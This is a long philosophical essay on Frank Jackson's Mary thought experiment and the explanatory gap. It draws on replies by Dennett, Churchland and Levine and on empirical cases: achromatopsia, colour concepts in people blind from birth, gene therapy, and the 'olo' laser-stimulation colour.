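Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who argued that there are no qualia, denied in 1991 that Mary would learn anything. He imagined that her captors try to trick her into mistaking blue for yellow by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. Dennett thought she would spot the trick at once, because she knows exactly how yellow and blue things affect a nervous system like hers. In his view, most people expect her to be fooled because they imagine someone who knows a great deal about the brain rather than everything about it.

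Dennett may be right that Mary could work out that the banana is blue, by noticing what it does to her or by putting herself in a brain scanner. But if she can tell how blue looks only after she has seen the banana, she has learned it by seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her as forming a new concept of the colour and attaching her old knowledge to it. To refute Jackson, Dennett needs the stronger claim that she knew how blue looks before she saw the banana.

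Paul Churchland, a Canadian philosopher who expected neuroscience to transform the way people describe their own minds, tried to make the stronger claim plausible. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (Churchland, 1985), he compared Mary to a trained musician. Most people hear a chord as a single sound, but a musician hears the notes in it. A very skilled musician who is told the name of an unusual chord can imagine its sound and then pick it out from three or four chords played aloud. Similarly, if Mary had learned to describe her own experiences of grey and white as firing rates in layers of the visual cortex, she might be able to imagine the state that other people call a sensation of red, and identify it when it occurs. Churchland's made-up example of this state is a firing rate of 90 hertz in a "gamma network". He suggested that a colour sensation might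 be made up of three elements, as a chord is made up of notes.

The musician, though, has heard the notes before. In a sense Mary has too, since all three kinds of cone respond when she looks at something white. But nobody has yet learned to pick out those separate responses in white, as a musician picks out the notes in a chord. Even the practised observers in Larimer and colleagues' experiment found lights in which they saw no trace of red or green, the opposite of picking out more components. Churchland could answer that the observers had the wrong concepts, and nobody can rule that out. But he has only described a skill that Mary might have, without giving much reason to expect it. If physical knowledge were enough, a scientist blind from birth should be able to imagine red as well.

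Nobody who judges Mary's case has her knowledge. Daniel Stoljar argues that we are badly placed to say what she could deduce, because we don't know the facts she would start from. In a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary would not know in her room what it is like to see red. This shows that philosophers did not invent the intuition, but the respondents, like everyone else, lacked the completed neuroscience that Mary has.

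### A lecture on ectoplasm

Churchland's main complaint was that Jackson had used "knows about" in two senses. Mary knows about colour vision in that she has mastered all the sentences in the textbooks. She lacks a representation of redness in whatever prelinguistic medium the brain uses for sensations. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other, and both may be about exactly the same thing. If so, we can learn from Mary's ignorance that brains store information in different ways, but not whether sensations are physical.

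Churchland supported this with a parody in which dualism is true and the mind consists of a non-physical substance he calls ectoplasm. Mary learns all about ectoplasm from her black-and-white television, including the laws that govern it and its role in vision, but she still doesn't know what it is like to see red. By Jackson's reasoning, dualism would then be false as well. Mary remains just as ignorant whether the lectures are about neurons or ectoplasm, so the trouble seems to come from learning by lecture.

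Jackson replied that dualists have no reason to accept the parody. A lecturer could tell Mary some things about qualia, for instance that the quale of yellow differs from that of blue nearly as much as white differs from black. That does not mean the lecturer could tell her everything about them. It is plausible that Mary's physical knowledge is complete, because nobody needs a colour television to learn physics, but it is not plausible that she knows everything about qualia.

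This is a fair defence of dualism, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on assuming a lecture can convey every physical fact. Owen Flanagan and Torin Alter have questioned that assumption. Flanagan separates the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the language of the physical sciences can express everything. If the look of red is a physical fact that only experience can reveal, Mary never knew every physical fact, and Jackson's first premise is false. One objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it then becomes hard to say what makes a fact physical. Moran answered in 2023 that a fact counts as physical if the facts of fundamental physics wholly account for it, whether or not anyone can learn it from them. Other philosophers conclude that Jackson should have targeted *objectivism*, the view that the world can be completely described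 in terms that people can understand whatever experiences they have had.

Who is right about the word "physical" matters less for the question of replacement. If the look of red is a physical fact that no lecture can convey, numbers in a lecture cannot convey it either. But qualitative words do not help Mary either. Her lecturer can call the tomato red, warm, and closer to orange than to green, and she still will not learn how it looks. Both words and numbers work for people who have seen colours, provided that, for numbers, they have also learned which ones go with which colours, as Schlick had with his frequencies. Mary's case therefore does not show that words can describe how red looks and numbers cannot.

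### Jackson changes his mind

Jackson believed that physical causes explain everything the body does, so in the 1982 paper he concluded that qualia are *epiphenomenal*, meaning that the brain produces them but they have no effect on anything physical. Awkwardly, the painfulness of pain would then play no part in making people cry out. Jackson defended his conclusion with two comparisons. In a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist seems to knock back the image of John Wayne's head, but the projector produces both. Polar bears evolved heavy coats, although the weight slows them down, because a warm coat is bound to be heavy. Qualia might likewise be a useless by-product of something useful. Years later he told Garvey that he had come to see this defence as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

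Jackson retracted the argument in 1998. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he wrote that "the redness of our reds" can be deduced in principle from enough information about the physical world. He treated this as an empirical claim, not one that follows from the meaning of "red", and compared it with motion. We can deduce everything about an object's motion from its position at each moment only if there is nothing more to motion in our world, and whether there is anything more is an empirical question. In some possible worlds, nobody could deduce the nature of colour experience from the physics, but Jackson now believed that ours is not one of them.

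His reason concerns the causes of Mary's new knowledge, and one can set it out in four steps:

1. People know what it is like to see red, when they are not seeing it, because an earlier experience left a trace in memory. A false trace would do just as well.
2. Mary's change from not knowing to knowing has a complete explanation in terms of physical causes.
3. We should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires.
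4. So we should not believe that what Mary learns goes beyond how things are physically.

In 1982 Jackson compared our knowledge of other people's qualia to inferring from one newspaper's report of a football result that another paper has reported it too. Neither report causes the other, but both have the same cause. The Postscript points out that we can make this inference only because past newspaper reports have affected us and so let us learn how they are connected, whereas epiphenomenal qualia have never affected anyone's brain.

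Jackson then had to explain why nearly everyone thinks that Mary learns a new fact. He suggested that seeing is an unusually quick way to get highly relational information, which normally takes work to gather. To find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, or whether a drug slows a disease, someone has to collect facts from many places. We usually learn at a glance only about an object's own features, such as its shape. On his view, colour experience gives us relational information at a glance, so it feels like learning about the inner nature of something. Since physics plainly doesn't describe this inner nature, people conclude that it must be non-physical.

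This explanation depends on *representationalism*, the view that what an experience is like consists in how it represents things as being. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the viewer's experience represents two equal lines on the page as unequal, although there are no unequal lines in the viewer's head. Jackson thinks that a person who sees a tomato is similarly in a state that represents the tomato as red, and that the mind contains no red item that physics could leave out. By 2003 he had combined representationalism with the ability view. He wrote that when Mary says seeing red is "like this", the word "this" has nothing suitable to refer to.

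One objection to Jackson's retraction is that its second step assumes that experiences do not act on the brain as non-physical causes, which many dualists believe they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another reply, that if Mary's new knowledge is not itself physical, qualia could cause it without causing anything physical. But it also acknowledges that dualists face a serious problem here. When a dualist says that physics leaves qualia out, there is presumably a physical explanation for why they say so, and that explanation does not involve qualia. Jackson's argument relies on this problem, which is the strongest part of his case.

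The argument does not show, however, that anyone could deduce how red looks. A physicalist who thinks that Mary learns an old fact in a new guise accepts Jackson's fourth step but still denies that she could have reached her new thought by reasoning. To show that she could have, Jackson also needs his view about water, that a complete physical story always allows the deduction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also unclear why representationalism should lead him to the ability view, since he could have said simply that Mary learns nothing. A representationalist version of the original argument may be possible too, because Mary knows which states represent tomatoes as red but still seems not to know what it is like to be in one.

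Jackson has since tried to say what the experience represents. In 2011 he told Garvey that either red is a property Mary already knew about under another name, or colour is an illusion and nothing has the property that tomatoes seem to have. He joked that he believed in the illusion on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays.

By January 2025 Jackson was defending a version of the first option, in an interview that Sobrado published as *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (2025). Jackson said that colours are locations in a space of similarities whose axes are hue, saturation and lightness. Surfaces occupy these locations because of how they reflect light, although the similarities are very hard to see in graphs of reflectance. People recognise a location at a glance, as they recognise a face. Mary knew the location too, but "her knowledge comes from a complex calculation". He thinks this dissolves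 the explanatory gap, at least for colour. He admitted that he still feels the force of his old view and sometimes has to remind himself of the case for the new one.

Mary could probably do the calculation. Byrne and Hilbert found that reflectance curves alone would not tell her that purple is similar to blue, but she also knows everything about people's eyes, brains and behaviour. She could reconstruct a map like Zimnicki and Rogers' by treating the colour names as mere sounds. She would then know that the tomato's colour lies near the one called "orange" and far from the one called "green". Jackson adds that pink could not be pink unless it lay between red and white. That may be true, but there may be more to pink than its location, just as a triangle must have three sides but also has a size. Jackson's solution works only if a colour's location is all there is to how it looks.

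### What Mary's case settles about replacement

Mary's case counts most clearly against the idea that a qualitative and a quantitative description mean the same thing. She understands every term in her textbooks, but she does not seem able to work out which of Marianna's slides is the red one just by reflecting on those terms. Jackson's later view does not answer this objection, because he makes the connection between the two descriptions depend on an empirical fact about our world.

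Mary's case does not refute Schlick and Feigl's claim that both descriptions pick out the same thing. It would do so only if she learned a non-physical fact. If she instead gains an ability, acquaintance with the experience, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, then the brain events she studied in her friends may be the same thing as their seeing red.

The main dispute is whether the look of red can in principle be deduced from physical facts. Dualists and most of their physicalist opponents say it cannot. Dennett and the later Jackson say it can, but neither has indicated how to derive more than how people react to red and where it lies among the other colours. Nemirow and Lewis hold that there is no further fact about how red looks, so Mary's physical knowledge leaves no fact underived. Even on their view, her numbers have not replaced seeing, because they did not give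 her the abilities she gained from one look at a tomato.

Mary can also explain why two different lights match, why drivers stop at traffic lights, and even why she will exclaim when she first sees a tomato. But she has never seen red or green, so she cannot yet ask why the brain process she has studied should go with the look of a tomato and not the look of grass. Once she leaves the room she can ask this, and her textbooks don't obviously contain the answer.

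## Real people in something like Mary's position

Nobody has had Mary's complete scientific knowledge of colour vision. But some people have learned a great deal about colours without seeing them, and a few have seen a colour for the first time as adults. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who never saw any colour, probably came closest to Mary.

### A vision scientist without working cones

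Nordby had complete achromatopsia, a rare inherited condition in which the cones do not work. He saw with his rods, the cells other people rely on in dim light. Bright daylight dazzled him, and as a child he sorted his red and black building blocks into one pile. After a doctorate on hearing, he moved to vision research, partly because colleagues in Oslo realised how useful his eyes would be to them. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, Nordby recounts that he learned the physics of colour, the physiology of the receptors and the meanings painters have given to colours, but that none of this gave him "an understanding of the essential character or quality of colours".

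Nordby knew that red things looked very dark grey to him, blue and green things middling grey, and yellow things light grey. All rods have the same pigment, so they reduce any light to a single number, as a single kind of cone would. At his first school the teacher hung up cards with the vowels in red and the consonants in black, and Nordby could see no difference. One autumn morning, when the lamps were on, the vowels looked dark grey. Lamplight contains a larger share of long wavelengths than daylight, so the red letters now reflected enough light for his rods to register.

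At about 14, Nordby looked at a tablecloth through a red plastic salad bowl and saw its red pattern turn almost white. Looking with and without the bowl gave him two shades of grey for each patch of cloth instead of one, and comparing them was roughly what the brain does with signals from two kinds of cone. He imagined glasses with strips of coloured filter along the top, which would let him name the colour of anything, but he had no means of making them. With such glasses he could have told ripe tomatoes from green ones by comparing greys. Lewis thought Mary gains the ability to recognise an experience of red, whereas the filters would only have helped Nordby to recognise red objects.

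Nordby once suspected that he could tell hues apart. While the brothers Bjørn and Ulf Stabell were measuring his sensitivity to different wavelengths, he thought he noticed slight differences in how far away the lights seemed. They spent the rest of the day testing this. The Stabells made mock changes to mislead him, and Nordby tried every trick he could think of to guess the hue, but he did no better than chance.

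A 2007 collection of philosophical essays included one by Nordby on Mary's case, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* calls his predicament "somewhat reminiscent" of hers. Unlike Mary, he had only the incomplete science of his own time, so his ignorance is no evidence about what someone could work out from a complete science. He also never came to see colour, so he could not compare what he knew before and after, as Mary can when she sees the tomato. He could only report that he had not learned from his studies what other people meant.

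### What people blind from birth know about colours

According to an old view that the National Eye Institute (2021) traces to John Locke, a blind person can learn that tomatoes are "red" and marigolds "yellow" but has no deeper understanding of colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this in 2021 with about 20 adults blind from birth and about as many sighted ones. They asked what colour objects such as lemons, cars and stop signs usually are, why each has its colour, and how likely two of the same kind are to share a colour.

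The blind participants did worse on the first question. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that one of them thought polar bears were black, but had a sensible explanation: black fur would absorb heat and keep the bear warm. On the other two questions, the groups gave very similar answers. Both expected two bananas to match in colour more often than two cars, and they made similar predictions about objects they had never heard of. In a report for the British Psychological Society, Barratt says this understanding almost certainly comes from language.

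The participants were therefore weakest on isolated facts and strongest on the reasons behind them, which is nearly the opposite of Locke's view. Yet none of the reasons requires knowing how a colour looks. The polar bear explanation, for example, relies on the fact that dark surfaces absorb more light, which a physicist can measure.

Similarity between colours is closer to what a colour map represents. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, compared 16 students blind from birth or early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15 on average, and 16 who could see. They ranked all 36 pairs of nine colour names from most to least similar. Marmor told them that two colours are similar if they blend into each other, as white blends into grey. Multidimensional scaling of the rankings produced a circle for every group, running from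 red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet. The early-blind group's circle differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

Individuals differed widely from the average. The two-dimensional map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted group's rankings, 72 per cent in the late-blind group's and 44 per cent in the early-blind group's. For one early-blind student it accounted for only 8 per cent. In an earlier experiment by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper, eventually published as *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, six participants blind from birth sorted the names into warm and cool colours, but their answers showed hardly any trace of a circle. Marmor suggested that six people might have been too few to show the range of what blind people know. Together, the experiments show that someone can learn the colour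 circle without seeing colours, but that many blind people know it only roughly.

Ten of Marmor's early-blind students said they had not thought of a rainbow or a colour wheel during the task, and their rankings produced as good a colour circle as those of the five who had. Most had learned what they knew about colour from conversations about rubies, sunsets or which clothes go together.

People can learn even a loose association, such as the heaviness of red, from language. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked 46 sighted people and 46 people who had lost their sight before the age of three and had no memory of colours whether red or yellow was heavier. Their statistics imply that 42 of the sighted participants and 31 of the blind ones chose red. The blind participants' preference is unlikely to be the result of guessing, but it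 is weaker than that of the sighted participants, so seeing colours seems to strengthen the association. A single forced choice is weak evidence about anyone's concept of red, though.

Alfonso Caramazza, a neuroscientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that when people blind from birth think about red, their brain activity is in the same areas as when they think about justice. This fits what people say in interviews. In *Non-visual colour*, Jonauskaite, Gierlinger and colleagues (2025) found that people who had never seen colours still had favourites and linked colours with emotions, but found colour more abstract than people who could remember it did. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but ignored colour when sorting them into groups.

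None of these participants knew the neuroscience of vision as Mary does, and they had learned almost everything they knew about colour from qualitative descriptions. From "red is warm, heavy and close to orange", they could relate red to other concepts. But Marmor expected that they would be unable to point to the red things if they were to gain sight.

### Red after gene therapy

Nobody has given colour vision to a person who has never had it, but some doctors have partly succeeded. In one form of achromatopsia, a faulty CNGA3 gene makes the cones fail, and surgeons can deliver a working copy to the retina. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (2023), McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues studied three adults and a seven-year-old child who had received the treatment in one eye.

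Standard clinical tests found no sign of colour vision, and the researchers might have stopped there without the patients' descriptions. One patient sent Ayelet McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers, said that it looked "glowing" and asked what colour it was. Another said that red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen, "like a different dimension", as McKyton told DeMarco in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*. The team then designed three tests to investigate these remarks.

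The first test measured how light each colour looked. Red looks nearly black to people who see only with rods, so the researchers expected it to look lighter through the treated eye. It did for the child but not for the adults. In the second test, the patients had to find a coloured stripe among grey stripes of many different intensities, so they couldn't rely on lightness to find it. All four could find a red stripe with the treated eye. One could also find yellow, and another could find both yellow and cyan. They couldn't find any of the coloured stripes with the untreated eye.

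In the third test, the patients looked for a red circle among grey ones. People with normal colour vision spot it immediately, however many grey circles there are. The patients searched slowly and took longer when there were more circles.

Physiology helps to explain why red was the colour that all four could detect. Rods and cones differ most in sensitivity at long wavelengths, so a weak signal from the cones should be most noticeable there. But the researchers' one guess about appearance, that red would look lighter, was wrong for the adults, and the theory gave no reason to expect a glow. The patients also described their experience before the measurements were made, and the researchers used those qualitative descriptions to decide what to measure.

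These patients probably do not see what other people call red. McKyton said she did not yet know whether they could tell colours apart. The rods may keep working in daylight and drown out the cones' signals, according to an article by the journalist Justin Jackson (2023), *Gene therapy to restore color vision in complete achromatopsia patients*, and the visual cortex may have developed differently after years without colour signals. Results elsewhere are also mixed. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* describes clear new cone signals in the visual cortex of two of four treated children. In a larger trial, 6 of 23 patients showed some improvement in colour vision, according to the review *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*. The OHSU Foundation, which raises money for a hospital in Oregon, describes a treated 60-year-old woman who finds that the colours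 on her phone look "somehow different" but does not recognise them as colours.

The patient with the bedspread resembles Nida-Rümelin's Marianna, who sees colours before she knows which is which. The patient had noticed something new and had to ask for its name. If she had known as much physiology as McKyton, she could have worked out the answer. A weak cone signal should show up first for red, so flowers that start to glow after the treatment are probably red. But she would have been reasoning from what she already saw, like Dennett's Mary with the blue banana.

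### Olo

People with normal vision would be in Mary's position for a single colour if someone showed them a colour that nobody had ever seen. Engineers and vision scientists at Berkeley and the University of Washington tried to do this in an experiment reported in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025).

The sensitivity of the M cones lies between those of the L and S cones and overlaps with them completely. Any natural light that excites the M cones therefore excites at least one of the other kinds too. Fong and colleagues express a colour, apart from its brightness, as the share of each cone type in the total response:

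(l, m, s) = (L, M, S) / (L + M + S)

All possible shares form a triangle, and natural lights fill only part of it. They don't reach the corner where only the M cones respond, (0, 1, 0). The researchers called the colour at this corner "olo", after the three digits.

To produce it, the researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each observer's retina and identified the type of each. They then tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and fired about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second at the M cones. The observer saw a square less than a degree across, slightly to one side of the centre of vision. The researchers estimate that only a third of the light absorbed by cones went into the intended cone, and the rest leaked into others nearby. One observer's cones were 60 per cent L, 32 per cent M and 8 per cent S. On this estimate, that observer's M cones received about 1/3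 + (2/3 × 0.32) = 55 per cent of the light, compared with 32 per cent from an untargeted beam. This moved the colour towards the corner, but not all the way.

The theory predicts that no ordinary light is vivid enough to match a colour outside the natural range unless that colour is made paler. Observers can test this by matching colours, as Wright's observers did in the 1920s. Five observers made 222 matches of olo and other colours. To match olo with nearly pure light from an adjustable laser, every observer tested had to add white to the olo. The matching wavelengths were between 501 and 512 nanometres. When the researchers deliberately aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, the square took on the ordinary colour of the laser. Observers could also see which way a red line was turned on an olo background, but could only guess when the pulses missed.

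When asked to name the colour, the five observers called it "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" or "green, a little blue". They always rated olo's vividness at the maximum, 4 out of 4, while the purest natural lights of similar hue averaged 2.9. Three of the observers were co-authors who knew the purpose of the study, although not which condition they were seeing. The other two were members of one of the laboratories who did not know the purpose. This weakens the evidence from the ratings more than that from the matches, because an observer who did not know which square was being shown could hardly fake the need to add white.

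The cone responses give the hue less directly than they give the position in the triangle. Byrne and Hilbert's sketch of a formula, for instance, implies that pure olo should look half green and half yellow, because M exceeds L by as much as L and M together exceed S, but observers saw a green with some blue in it. The leaking light may partly explain the blue, but people also called a background green or blue-green when it was produced by a laser that hardly affects the S cones. A better method is to draw a straight line from white towards the M corner and note where it leaves the natural range. That happens near 500 nanometres, where people with normal vision see a bluish green. But this method relies on people's earlier reports of how 500-nanometre light looks. It is also approximate, because adding white to a light can change its hue slightly, so undiluted olo may differ slightly in hue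 from the lights that matched the paler version.

John Barbur, a vision scientist in London who had no part in the work, told reporters in 2025 that olo was only a more saturated green, not a new colour. The two sides agree about the measurements but not about what counts as a colour. If every distinguishable shade is a colour, olo is new, since no natural light matches it. But if a new colour has to be a new hue, olo probably isn't one, because the observers described it with hue names they already had. Jackson's Fred, who sees two colours where others see only red, reports something much more radical.

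Olo is more like a case that David Hume discussed in the eighteenth century. Hume asked whether someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could picture the missing shade, and decided that he could. *What Would It Mean to See a New Color?* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes this case from Rivka Galchen's *New Yorker* article on olo. The missing blue lies between shades the person knows, whereas olo lies beyond the most vivid teal anyone has seen. Someone who knows teal can still get some idea of olo by imagining the difference between a pale teal and a vivid one, then imagining another step in the same direction.

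### A blue as dark as black

Paul Churchland had predicted unfamiliar colours twenty years before olo, in *Chimerical Colors* (2005). He was answering the complaint that brain science only matches signals to sensations after people have reported the sensations. He used Hurvich and Jameson's theory to work out what people would see if its opposed signals were fatigued. After someone has stared at a yellow patch, the yellow-blue signal should shift towards blue for a while. If the person then looks at something black, the white-black signal stays at black, so the theory predicts a patch that is blue yet as dark as the black around it. No ordinary surface looks like this, because a surface that reflects hardly any light cannot also produce a strong blue signal. Churchland printed coloured plates so that readers could test the prediction themselves.

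This answers the complaint, since the prediction comes first and concerns how something will look. But it is less precise than the prediction about olo. Fong and colleagues point out that colours of this kind are hard to measure because they depend on a fleeting state of the eye. The predicted hue may also be wrong, since the recent study of after-images found that yellow leaves a purple after-image, not a blue one. A model based on tired cones might correct the hue and keep the prediction that the patch will look as dark as its surroundings.

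Churchland's readers knew what blue and black look like, and could combine the two. Nordby could have followed the argument equally well. He would have concluded that people see a patch as dark as black that they call "blue". But he would still not have known what they meant by "blue".

### Why the knowledge argument survives, unproved

A colour scientist can predict that an observer will see olo, that it will be more vivid than any natural light, and that it will lie next to teal. The observers still learned exactly how it looks by seeing it. The prediction places olo among other colours, which tells people how it looks only if they already know how some of those neighbouring colours look. The more they know about the neighbours, the less they have left to discover. Olo's observers had a whole range of greens and blues to start from, while a person with achromatopsia has none.

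The physicalist replies to Jackson fit this evidence, though a dualist might take it as support for him. An observer who sees olo may gain the ability to imagine it, or a new way of thinking about a brain state that the researchers had already described. The evidence also differs from Jackson's case, because the knowledge argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is about what someone could deduce from the complete physical truth, and no real person has had more than a small part of that.

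The evidence does not refute Jackson either. People blind from birth can know the colour circle and explain why things have the colours they do, but Jackson allowed that Mary knew all of that. The successful predictions about appearance were for people who had already seen colours. To refute him, someone would have to work out how a colour looks without starting from any other colour, and nobody in these studies did.

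A future experiment might come closer to Mary's position. Adult squirrel monkeys given a third kind of cone by gene therapy behaved as if they had three-colour vision, but monkeys cannot describe what they see. Fong and colleagues suggest using their laser to stimulate some of a person's cones as if they contained a fourth pigment. If the brain learned to use the extra signal, the person might see a colour as new as Fred's. Scientists could first tell a volunteer everything they knew about the expected experience, then show her several unfamiliar colours and ask her to pick out the one they had described. Even if she chose correctly, she might have relied on which colours it resembled, without having known beforehand how it would look.

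## Why this brain process goes with red and not with green

After Mary has seen a tomato, she knows both how red looks and what her brain does when she sees it. The philosopher Joseph Levine argued that she still could not explain why the two go together, a problem he called the "explanatory gap" in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). He used R for the whole physical account of seeing red, including the wavelengths that the retina detects and the cells that tell them apart, and G for the same account of seeing green.

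R explains why someone who looks at a ripe apple calls it "red", and why that person can't tell certain lights apart. But Levine found nothing in R to explain why the apple looks the way ripe apples do and not the way cucumbers do. As evidence, he pointed out that we can just as easily imagine G going with the look of the apple and R with the look of the cucumber. If R explained the look of red, we should be able to see what is wrong with imagining this.

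Levine adapted the point from Saul Kripke's argument against physicalism. Kripke held that if heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else. When heat seems as if it could have been something else, he argued, we are really imagining a different thing that feels hot and makes mercury expand. Pain also seems as if it could have been something other than the firing of certain nerve cells (philosophers usually cite "C-fibres"), but we can't explain away this impression as we did with heat, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not a brain state. Levine thought this went too far, and that the impression shows only that the physical account leaves something unexplained.

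### Heat and boiling water

Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever makes mercury expand, some gases rise and so on. Levine calls this the causal role of heat, and claims that the notion included nothing else. Physics explains how moving molecules can play this role, so it leaves nothing about heat unexplained. Pain has a causal role too. It warns people of damage and makes them pull away, and a description of nerve cells can explain how. But the notion of pain also includes how it feels, and the description seems to fit that feeling no better than any other.

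One might object that people also think of heat as what feels warm, and that the motion of molecules doesn't explain this feeling. Levine agreed that it doesn't, but replied that the feeling is itself an experience, so the objection is another instance of the problem he raised.

Ten years later Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, used the boiling point of water to show what a good explanation achieves. Some fast-moving molecules near the surface escape the attraction of their neighbours. As the water gets hotter, more of them escape, and the pressure they exert rises. At 212 degrees Fahrenheit at sea level, this pressure equals that of the atmosphere, so large bubbles form and burst at the surface. Someone who understands the full explanation cannot conceive of H₂O failing to boil at that temperature while the rest of chemistry stays the same. They can still conceive of some other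 substance behaving like water. But a brain process and an experience each seem conceivable without the other.

Explanations like that of water in chemistry have two stages. We first analyse the ordinary concept of water into a causal role, which is what water does, such as being liquid at room temperature. Chemists then discover which substance does these things and explain why. The first stage is hard to carry out for the look of red, because we pick it out by the look itself, not by what it does.

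Levine admitted that this contrast needs a theory of concepts that he didn't have. If everything people believe about water helps determine their concept of it, each discovery changes the concept, and chemists end up explaining something other than what they set out to explain. If only some beliefs determine it, someone has to say which, and every candidate seems to have counterexamples. This makes it hard to say exactly why the explanation of boiling succeeds, but it gives little reason to doubt that it does.

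### The gravitational constant

Some facts have no explanation, and the link between R and the look of red might be one of them. Levine considered a comparison with gravity. The force between two masses is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where r is the distance between them and G is now the gravitational constant, not the story of seeing green. Physicists measure this constant and do not derive it from any more basic law. Yet nobody complains that gravity therefore fails to explain why apples fall.

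Levine replied that brute facts belong at the bottom level of physics. Only highly organised physical systems are conscious, and it would be odd for a new brute fact to appear at that level. He took physicalism to imply that if fundamental physics can't describe something in its own terms, some mechanism it can describe must make that thing intelligible. A difference in number also supports his reply. A single gravitational constant covers every pair of masses in the universe, whereas experience might require separate brute facts for red, green and the smell of coffee.

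A dualist can accept such facts. The philosopher David Chalmers, who in 1995 gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why there is any experience at all, thinks fundamental laws connect physical systems with experiences. Nicholas Unwin objects that nobody has any idea what these laws would look like. In *Why Do Colours Look the Way They Do?* (2011), he points out that a law on which systems of a certain kind are conscious would not be enough, because it would not specify whether they see red or smell coffee. So dualists haven't yet answered Levine's question about R either.

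### Which physical state is it?

Levine also argued that even if an experience is identical to a physical state, we can't find out exactly which one. Suppose we meet aliens who sort tomatoes and talk about colours just as we do, but whose nervous systems use hydraulic valves instead of nerve cells. If the look of red is the state that R describes, they never experience it. But it might be a broader state: either the one R describes or the corresponding activity in the valves. Every observation of humans fits both hypotheses equally well.

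If we knew which feature of R explains the look of red, we could check whether the valves have it too. Without an explanation, we don't know how similar to ours a brain has to be to have the same experience. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker proposed excluding "either-or" states, because nerve cells alone explain what the experience does in humans. Levine replied that this assumes the look depends on what the experience does, which is the point in dispute. Levine's argument therefore creates a difficulty even for someone who, like Feigl, already accepts that there is only one series of events.

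He called this "a very undesirable consequence of materialism", but he did not conclude that materialism, or physicalism, is false. What people can imagine depends on their ideas, and even very clear ideas may not correspond to what is possible. R might be the look of red although nobody can see why. Levine also thought there was a strong reason to be a physicalist, since it is hard to understand how non-physical experiences could affect behaviour.

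### Hardin's channels

C. L. Hardin, an American philosopher who knew the science of colour vision well, answered Levine in 1987 with a paper subtitled "Closing the Explanatory Gap". Levine's example works best if the look of red is a simple quality about which there is nothing more to say. Hardin argued that colours have a rich structure, and that opponent-process theory explains much of it. Unwin lists the main examples:

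| How colours look | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|
| Orange looks mixed, but one red does not | Orange involves two opponent channels, the pure red only one |
| Nothing looks reddish green | The cells in one channel can't be excited and inhibited at once |
| Red and yellow look warm, green and blue cool | Warm colours excite a channel and cool ones inhibit it |
| Yellow looks lighter than red | The eye's response to lightness peaks near the yellow part of the spectrum |

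If this is right, R and G are not interchangeable, because R involves excitation, which fits a warm colour, and G involves inhibition, which fits a cool one.

In a text reproduced by the MIT Open Learning Library, Hardin requires that whatever theorists identify colours with must have counterparts to hue, saturation and brightness, to the unique hues and to the opposition between them. Reflectances fail this test because, as *Philosophy and Color* observes, it makes no sense to call a reflectance elementary or mixed. But Dedrick, in *Can Colour Be Reduced To Anything?*, argues that Hardin's own reduction of colour experiences to states of the nervous system faces a parallel objection. Later physiology strengthens this objection, because nobody has yet found the red-green and yellow-blue channels that Hardin's explanations need. Unwin concedes that little evidence also connects warm colours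 with excitation.

Levine's reply in *Cool Red* (1991) does not depend on these doubts. He argued that showing two colours differ in structure doesn't explain how either looks. We could conceive of a cool red or a warm green, so whatever makes red warm does not explain the rest of its look. Horst reviews research on vision in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties* (2005) and similarly concludes that the science explains some facts about how things look but does not close the gap.

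Even the first row of the table relies on an unstated assumption. Activity in two channels explains why orange looks mixed only if having two active channels makes a colour look as if it has two components. This doesn't always hold, since white excites all three kinds of cone and nobody sees three components in it.

### Explaining without reducing

Unwin agrees with Levine that a difference in structure is not in itself an explanation. The fact that yellow is lighter than red, for example, does not explain why green looks green and not blue. But he thinks warmth is different. We can form some idea of a "supersaturated yellow", which would be to ordinary yellow as red is to pink, but we have no idea what a cool red would look like, because warmth seems to be part of redness. If neuroscientists found that warm colours stimulate the parts of the brain that register warmth on the skin, we would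 learn something about why red looks as it does.

Unwin imagines extending this into a colour synthesiser, like the machines musicians use to make new sounds. A musician can often tell roughly what an unfamiliar combination of settings will sound like. The colour synthesiser would have three switches for hue. The first would be set to 1 for unmixed hues and 2 for mixed ones, the second to 1 for warm hues and −1 for cool ones, and the third to 1 for "sharp" or "citrusy" hues and −1 for the rest. Hues that are neither one nor the other get a 0.

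| Hue | Unmixed or mixed | Warm or cool | Sharp or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Orange | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellowish green | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Turquoise | 2 | −1 | 0 |
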